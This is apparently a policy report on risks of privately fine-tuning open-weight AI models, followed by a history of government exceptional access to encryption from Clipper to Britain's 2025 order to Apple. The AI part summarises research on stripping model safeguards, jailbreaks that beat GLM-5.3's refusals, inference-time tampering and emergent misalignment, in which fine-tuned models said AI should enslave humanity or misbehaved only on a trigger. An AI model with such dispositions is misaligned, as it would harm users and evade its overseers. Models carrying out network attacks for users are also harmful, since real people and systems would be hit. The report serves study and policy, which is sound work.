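*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests survives when someone else has the weights. The researchers tampered with each of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They then scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90 percent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, some models looked very harmful despite having lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful.

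Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering, with a worst-case score above 0.74. That includes five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against it. Hossain and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a hospital could do this to its own model by accident.

These scores mostly measure a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions. An 8-billion-parameter model may answer one in confident detail and still get it wrong. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They call the product effective dangerous capability, and define the safety gap as how much it rises when someone removes the model's safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen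 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widens as models get larger.

Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10 to 90 percent in two models, and that the smaller model answers 30 percent of the questions correctly and the larger 70 percent. If the score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, the smaller model's score rises from 0.03 to 0.27, a gap of 0.24, and the larger model's rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. Random guessing gets 25 percent on a test with four options, so most of the smaller model's gap is an artefact of the test.

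The Llama and Qwen models in that study are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is a weak proxy for carrying out an attack. The pattern probably still holds, because it follows from larger models knowing more. Removing the refusals from a phone model in late 2026 would make very little harmful knowledge available. A model the size of GLM-5.3 could provide a great deal once its refusals were removed, if it had refused harmful requests to begin with.

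People who want a model without safeguards often don't have to make one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The researchers conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

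### Adding dangerous skill

Removing refusals gives a user access to what a model already knows, but fine-tuning can also teach it more. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* is the most direct public test of how much more. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which it could not recall after release. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

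Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capability. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of these results.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but it also had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so the test was demanding for its time. The result is much less reassuring now, because anyone repeating the exercise in late 2026 would start from a much stronger model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, well after o3. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists many benchmark scores but no comparable worst-case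 test.

GLM-5.3 is evidence of how much skill further training can add. Within a two-hour limit, it solved 105 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A hobbyist with a desktop computer can't do post-training on this scale. It is unclear how much a small, skilled group could add, and the answer matters a lot for any rule.

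Developers may be able to make dangerous skills harder to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. Their strongest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the total. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, and the filtering took less than one percent of the computation used in training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and did as well as the others on everything else the researchers tested.

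O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly broke one of the other safeguards. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion in each model's original training, and a determined group could use more.

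A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it during use, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with this kind of retrieval. Because late-2026 models routinely use search tools, filtering would probably protect less in practice than it did in the main experiment. The models tested were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on a four-option biology test.

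Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They think filtering works best for whole scientific fields and less well for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. It may not work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. So filtering could make private fine-tuning of future models safer in biology, but it can't change weights people have already downloaded.

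### Misbehaviour nobody intended

Someone can also damage a model without meaning to. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity or offering dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned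 model's rate was about 6 percent. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5 percent of the time.

Several comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, so coding data alone did not cause the misalignment. A model trained on the same flawed code also behaved normally when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. It seems to matter whether the assistant in the examples deceives the user. The misaligned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike a model fine-tuned to comply with them, so a loss of refusals does not explain the misalignment.

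An auditor who saw only the code would find the same flaws in the dataset that caused the problem and in the security-class dataset, which did not. Behavioural tests work better, since a few dozen open-ended questions would expose a model that misbehaves 20 percent of the time. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

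Later work has reproduced the effect and made it stronger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40 percent while 99 percent of answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, could produce it in a larger one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect in reasoning models trained by trial and error as well, and also reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

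Most of this evidence comes from asking models questions and having another AI model grade the answers, so we can infer less from it about what a misaligned model would do with real tools. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more or less prone to the problem. A hospital is unlikely to train on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, but it might inherit a dataset with flaws nobody has noticed. Testing the finished model would probably reveal the damage, and repairing it takes little effort, so the danger is greatest where the owner doesn't know to test the model and nobody else can.

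Emergent misalignment can occur in models far too small to count as capable. A misaligned model running on a phone might give the phone's owner bad advice, which is an ordinary product safety problem. The same fault in an agent that can break into networks could do much more damage.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People can privately fine-tune only models whose weights they can obtain, so the best open-weight models set the upper limit on what most people can adapt. The clearest official estimate of that limit comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that require an expert with at least ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these,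 The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

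AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. A group that fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for hacking might narrow the gap further. The estimate also covers only cyber tasks, and AISI warns against applying it to anything else.

Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models:

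| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: tasks that ended with full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | – |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The first model to finish it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Real networks are usually harder than The Last Ones, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found a clear improvement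 over GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's harder set of challenges.

GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 within weeks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks without human help. According to AsiaOne, it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains from worries about open ones, but their findings fit CAISI's.

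*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, combines results from several tests and finds a longer lag for the same model. Irregular also found a wide gap. GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The lag probably depends on the task. Open-weight models do relatively well on short, well-defined problems and fall further behind on long attacks in which one mistake can end the attempt.

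Even a lag of seven months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. The network, called Zero Energy, has no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in. If the recent lag held, people could download weights with similar ability by about mid-2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models had made since the spring.

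### If safeguards come off without training

Someone who wants an open-weight model's help with an attack may not need to fine-tune it. This is a good argument against restricting fine-tuning, and these findings support it.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests on three open-weight models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. The developers of two had built in safeguards meant to last, one during pretraining and the other by making the model degrade under harmful fine-tuning. Without changing the weights, the researchers altered the models' instructions or their internal calculations while they ran. The rate of harmful answers rose substantially, at a much lower cost than retraining. A ban on unaudited fine-tuning would not cover this kind of tampering, because it involves no fine-tuning.

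Some of the strongest open-weight models can be misused with little or no tampering. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. A rule against fine-tuning away refusals would provide almost no protection against misuse of models like these.

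Supporters of a rule can reply that fine-tuning also adds skill, which tampering with a finished model can't do. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows that further training can make the same base model much more dangerous. A group with expert data that isn't on the web could teach a model things no search tool would find. This argument would be stronger if developers adopted the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, because fine-tuning would then become one of the main ways to restore the missing knowledge.

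The evidence for this reply is still limited. Z.ai had the resources of a large AI company, and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous achieved only modest gains. Neither case shows what a small group could do privately with a 2026 model. For weights that are already public, restricting fine-tuning to preserve refusals is hard to justify, but restricting it to stop well-equipped groups from adding dangerous skills is easier to justify. Such a rule would not need to cover most people who fine-tune models.

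### Which of the four cases involve a capable model today

The phone federation's model is not capable enough to matter, because a model small enough to run on a phone has little dangerous knowledge to release. A faulty update could still make millions of phones give bad advice, but the company can test the final weights before sending them out.

A hospital consortium usually would not need a capable model either. A model with tens of billions of parameters should be able to draft letters and summarise records, and no public test shows that such models give substantial help with severe harm. But the members could choose a stronger model, such as GLM-5.3. Its weights take up about 750 GB at 8 bits each, and eight of the data-centre chips that participants brought to the Covenant run have enough memory to hold them, with well over a terabyte in total. The consortium would then have a capable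 model before any fine-tuning. Training it on discharge letters probably would not make it better at hacking, but could weaken any refusals it has.

The models that open networks have pretrained so far, such as Covenant's and Agora's, are too weak to count as capable. A network could instead fine-tune a leading open-weight model, as Nous Research did with a mid-sized one. Participants with machines like Covenant's could probably each hold a copy of GLM-5.3 and jointly train an adapter for it. They could join from anywhere, and if they kept their data private and masked their updates, nobody could check what they were teaching the model. No public project has done this yet, but the hardware and most of the methods exist.

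Most people cannot fine-tune a model capable enough to matter on a home computer. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 375 GB, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 but only three fine-tuned ones. A wealthy enthusiast could buy a server big enough to fine-tune it at home, and would then have a capable model that no one else could inspect. Other home users are limited to models the size of Hermes or smaller. Those models keep improving, and institutes that test only the strongest open-weight models could easily miss the point at which a smaller one becomes capable enough to matter.

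## Government access to encrypted data and what came of it

Outsiders can't inspect encrypted calls, messages and files either, and governments have argued about this for more than thirty years. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Police and intelligence agencies have repeatedly asked companies to build their products so that officials can read the data too. Security researchers have answered that this would make everyone's data less safe. Enough time has now passed to check many of the predictions both sides made.

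### Warrants and exceptional access

An ordinary warrant lets officials search for something that exists, or orders someone to hand over something they have. If a company can read a customer's emails, a warrant can require it to produce them. End-to-end encryption can make a valid warrant useless because the company has only scrambled data to hand over. Only the people in a conversation hold the keys to it, and only the user's own devices hold the keys to stored files.

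Exceptional access is a built-in way for an authority to read encrypted data. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) takes the term from a 1996 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which used it to mean access outside the intended bounds of the original transaction.

A warrant usually concerns a particular suspect, but exceptional access has to be built into every customer's copy of a product in advance, because nobody knows who the suspects will be. A law can therefore require a judge's approval for each search and still affect the security of millions of people whom the police will never investigate. As a result, the two sides often argue about different things. Officials defend the individual search, which Abelson and colleagues did not oppose, while critics object to the capability that makes it possible.

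### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls and plugged in between a telephone and its handset. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

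The alternative was the Clipper chip, which used key escrow, meaning that someone else keeps a copy of the key for the authorities. A wiretap on a Clipper phone would have worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and its own secret unit key. It splits the unit key into two shares and deposits them with two separate agencies.
2. When two people start a call, their devices agree on a fresh 80-bit key for that call.
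3. Before any speech, the chip sends a 128-bit packet containing its serial number (32 bits), the call's key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). A further key, common to all the chips, encrypts the whole packet.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap record the packet along with the call, and decrypt the packet to learn the serial number.
5. They show their authorisation to both agencies, combine the two shares to get the unit key, recover the call's key and listen.

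Splitting the key protected it against a single corrupt agency. If the shares were 1011 and 0110, the police would compare them digit by digit, writing 1 wherever they differed and 0 wherever they matched, to get the key 1101. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, for the same reason that someone with one masked update learns nothing from it in secure aggregation.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a voluntary product that would protect law-abiding Americans and preserve lawful wiretaps. The administration would not rule out restricting other kinds of encryption. Critics asked why criminals would use a system the government had announced it could decrypt, who would protect the database of keys, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher from the NSA. They also doubted that companies would pay for special chips when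 ordinary software was beginning to do the same job. In 1994 Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

Only AT&T ever made a full product around the system. The government tried several revised versions of key escrow but had given up by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks that even a flawless chip would have failed, because the key database was too attractive a target and the hardware made cheap encryption expensive again. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry settled the matter by warning that key escrow would hold back the growth of American technology companies. Abelson and colleagues also mention resistance from US allies. These explanations are compatible, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a product to which the US government held the keys.

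### The end of strict export controls

Americans were free to use any encryption they liked in the United States. The government's leverage came from export law, which classed encryption as a munition. A company needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and so did anyone who put free encryption software online for download. Most companies didn't want to maintain separate domestic and foreign versions, so the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States.

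For much of the 1990s, exporters could usually get approval only for keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in under 13 days. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using idle computers. A 128-bit key has $2^{88}$ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

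Officials warned that strong encryption would help criminals, spies and terrorists hide, while companies warned that export controls would lose them customers to foreign competitors. The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996. By about 2000, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, the Clinton administration had relaxed the export rules and stopped pushing for domestic controls. Companies then built strong encryption into ordinary products, including web browsers and online shops.

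The old export rules still weakened security fifteen years after they lapsed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use export-grade encryption, because software still supported it.

### The 2015 warning

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013, Apple and other companies encrypted more of their customers' data. The FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to it. Neither described how access should work. Comey said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and left the engineering to companies.

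Abelson and colleagues, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, responded with *Keys under doormats*. Many of them had written a 1997 study that concluded key escrow would be less secure, more expensive and much more complex than ordinary encryption. In 2015 they expected even greater damage, for three technical reasons.

Giving authorities exceptional access to encrypted messages would reverse the protection of forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each decryption key immediately after use. With forward secrecy, a thief who breaks into a server can't read last year's messages, because the keys to them no longer exist. For an authority to read those messages later, someone would have to keep the keys or an equivalent.

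They also expected dangerous mistakes, because hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add access features to their software, and each feature could interact with others in unforeseen ways. Police would use the features secretly, which would make them hard for outsiders to test.

Finally, whoever held the access keys would become a target. Security engineers normally keep such keys offline or divide them among several people, but police wanted access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that Chinese hackers had already broken into a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn who the US authorities were watching.

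They also raised a problem that better engineering can't solve. If Britain can demand access from a foreign company, China can do the same, and someone must decide which governments deserve it. They predicted that other countries would follow Britain, which was then preparing new surveillance legislation. Britain passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016, and Australia passed a law on technical assistance in 2018. The US Congress did not pass a general mandate for access.

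### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015, Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but didn't know its passcode. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes the resulting court fight as perhaps the first time encryption became a topic of dinner-table discussion.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for this one phone. The software would remove the delays after wrong guesses, stop the phone from erasing itself after ten of them, and let a computer enter passcodes. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, and the phone needed about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in under 14 minutes.

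Apple had helped with data it could reach, but refused to write this software. It said it could not guarantee that the tool would be used on only one phone, and that other police forces and governments would demand the same help. The FBI replied that the request concerned only one phone, used by a dead terrorist, that his employer owned the phone and had consented to the search, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

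The courts never settled the dispute. In March, a day before a hearing, the FBI said an outside party had offered a way into the phone. It soon unlocked the phone and withdrew the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all its own technical units and contractors before telling the court it needed Apple's help, and that one contractor was close to a solution at the time.

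The episode weakens the claim that investigators had no alternative, but their alternative also depended on a security flaw. When a government buys knowledge of a flaw and keeps it secret, everyone with the same model of phone stays exposed until the manufacturer finds and fixes the flaw. But in this case the government did not have to force the company to create a weakness.

### The GCHQ officials' principles, 2018

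Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, tried to make the debate more concrete by setting out six principles in an essay for the website Lawfare. Among other things, they wrote that access should be targeted and proportionate and should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users, that governments can't expect to succeed every time, and that transparency is essential.

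Levy and Robinson suggested that a messaging company could quietly add a police officer to a suspect's chat. The company would only need to stop the suspect's app from announcing the officer. It would not need to break the encryption or store a master key, because messaging apps already encrypt group messages separately for each participant. Levy and Robinson compared this to attaching clips to a telephone line.

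Critics called it the ghost proposal. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, signed an open letter against it. They argued that encryption is of little use if people can't find out who holds the keys to a conversation. The company would have to ship an app that could hide participants, and a hacker or corrupt employee could use the same feature. The proposal avoided the database of keys that made Clipper risky, but still required a hidden capability in everyone's software. No major messaging company has announced adopting it.

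Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls two further claims from the essay. Levy and Robinson expected the workings of any such scheme to become public eventually, and they doubted that criminals would abandon a service just because they had learned of the scheme. The British government's later dispute with Apple bore out the first claim.

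### Hackers in the wiretap systems, 2024

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build in a way for police with a court order to intercept calls. It generally does not require them to decrypt what their customers encrypt themselves, so it is much narrower than Clipper. Even so, Abelson and colleagues already knew of a few cases in which outsiders had exploited such systems. In Greece, intruders used the interception features in Vodafone's network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister, in 2004 and 2005.

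In late 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign spy agency can use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered.

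This is the best evidence for the prediction that access systems become targets, though it has limits. As far as the public record shows, the hackers got in through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment and then reached the wiretap systems, so the 1994 law may not have made the break-in possible. They would have stolen call records even without the law. But the wiretap systems were another valuable target, and experienced companies with large security budgets failed to protect them.

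In December 2024 officials from both agencies advised Americans to use encrypted communications. The FBI had worried about encryption for decades and still wanted companies to be able to provide data in response to a warrant.

### The British order to Apple

Apple's iCloud service stores backups, photographs and other files from its customers' devices. By default, Apple holds the keys to much of this data and can hand it over in response to a warrant. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, or ADP, keeps the keys only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot provide the data in readable form.

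Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act in January 2025. Such a notice can require a company to maintain the ability to provide data, and the company may not disclose the notice. Citing court documents, Computer Weekly reports that the notice covered Apple users worldwide and several categories of iCloud data, including those protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), and required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". Officials would still need a warrant to obtain any particular person's data.

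The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK and said existing users would have to turn it off. Apple said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. It also said 15 other categories of iCloud data would stay end-to-end encrypted by default. British customers lost an extra layer of protection against anyone who broke into Apple's servers, while customers elsewhere kept it.

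This did not satisfy an order with worldwide reach, and the American government objected. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the tribunal's first public judgment on the dispute, quotes President Trump comparing the demand to "something, you know, that you hear about with China." In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a second order in September, limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody outside the case knows whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Apple still could not offer ADP in Britain.

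Apple had challenged the first order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim in October 2025 because of "a change in circumstances". The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued a separate claim with two individuals. *Britain didn’t drop its Apple backdoor* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Apple had returned to the tribunal to fight the narrower order.

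#### The November 2026 judgment

Throughout, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. In 2025 it asked the tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's claim secret and leave the hearing off the public list. Singh and Johnson refused, and called a completely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step".

On 19 November 2026 Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges now hearing the case, confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The judges could not simply substitute their own opinion for the minister's, so they examined how the government had behaved. They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised press briefings about the order, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal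 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior members of the US administration. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a letter complaining that this permission covered the vice president and attorney general but excluded further discussion with Congress.

The government said it had investigated the apparent leaks and found no source, but gave no details. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government produced no assessment showing that disclosures in the tribunal's April 2025 judgment had caused any harm. The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

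The judgment confirms very little else. The notice's contents remain secret for now, so reports about its scope still depend on journalists and earlier court documents. The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and according to Stanciuc the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. These are whether the power extends to interception outside the UK and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

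#### The government's case

Martin quotes a government spokesperson as saying that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not operate "beyond the reach of the law". A judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car, and the government sees the online world as no different. The spokesperson said that the powers have strict safeguards and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. Apple has lawfully helped investigators for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." The government believes that elected governments and independent judges should make decisions about public safety, and that these decisions should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies."

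The point about democratic authority is serious, because when Apple introduced ADP, an unelected company changed what the police could obtain with a valid warrant. The analogy with a house or car is weaker. Searching a car doesn't require every manufacturer to stop selling better locks, but this order led Apple to withdraw a security feature from all its British customers. The government's claim that the notice merely preserves an existing ability is accurate for data that Apple could already read, but not for data protected by ADP, which Apple couldn't read.

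Secrecy made the argument harder to test. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, told Martin that an order that could remove encryption for millions of people doesn't deserve the same protection from disclosure as a live police operation. Details about a suspect can stay secret while the public debates whether companies may sell a product that only its owner can unlock.

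### Podchasov v. Russia, 2024

The European Court of Human Rights had considered a similar demand a year before the British order. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, told the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the communications of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for all its users. Russian courts fined the company and ordered internet providers to block it.

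Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the suspects, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2024 the judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life. They accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but found a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate because it risked forcing a company to weaken security for everyone. They also noted that investigators had other methods that left the encryption intact.

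The ruling matters in Britain because the UK belongs to the same human rights convention, and British courts must take the Strasbourg court's judgments into account. But it doesn't decide the Apple case. Russian law also required companies to store everyone's messages, and gave the FSB access with few safeguards against abuse. In Britain, an independent judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and the government can argue that this makes its power proportionate. The campaigners can reply that a judge's approval does nothing for the security of people who lose their encryption because of a notice.

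### Checking the forecasts

In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 percent of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. Investigators now call this loss of access "going dark". The forecast was badly wrong. Blaze checked the official figures for 2010, a decade after the export rules relaxed, and found that police had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps. It did not prevent them from recovering the evidence in any of the six.

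The FBI may still have been right about what new telephone technology would have done without the 1994 interception law, which Congress passed partly in response to such warnings. Most people did not yet use end-to-end encryption in 2010, and WhatsApp turned it on for all its users only in 2016. Wiretap statistics can also understate the effect of encryption, since an investigator who knows that a suspect uses an encrypted app may not bother to request a wiretap.

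Later police figures are unreliable as well. In 2017 the FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones that year. In 2018 it admitted it had counted some phones more than once, and The Washington Post reported the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still many phones, and some may have held evidence of serious crimes that police could not get elsewhere.

The critics' forecasts are harder to assess. They predicted that thieves would steal escrowed keys, but no government put key escrow into mass-market products, so nobody has seen a theft on that scale. The intrusions in Greece, at Google and at the American telephone companies support the prediction indirectly. Abelson and colleagues also doubted that companies like Facebook and Twitter would exist if the law had required every application to support government access. No one can test that, and both companies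 grew despite many other regulations.

It is also unclear from the record whether criminals would avoid a service that police could read. Levy and Robinson thought most would stay. Many criminals use ordinary apps carelessly, but others paid for specially encrypted phones from companies such as EncroChat.

Investigators found other ways to read messages sent on those phones. French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat in 2020, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, which sold over 12,000 devices to criminals. More routinely, police bought tools to unlock phones, used records of who contacted whom, or obtained unencrypted copies. Blaze explains that encryption stops mass interception, but these methods work because a readable copy of a message or its key usually exists on some computer that the police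 can reach.

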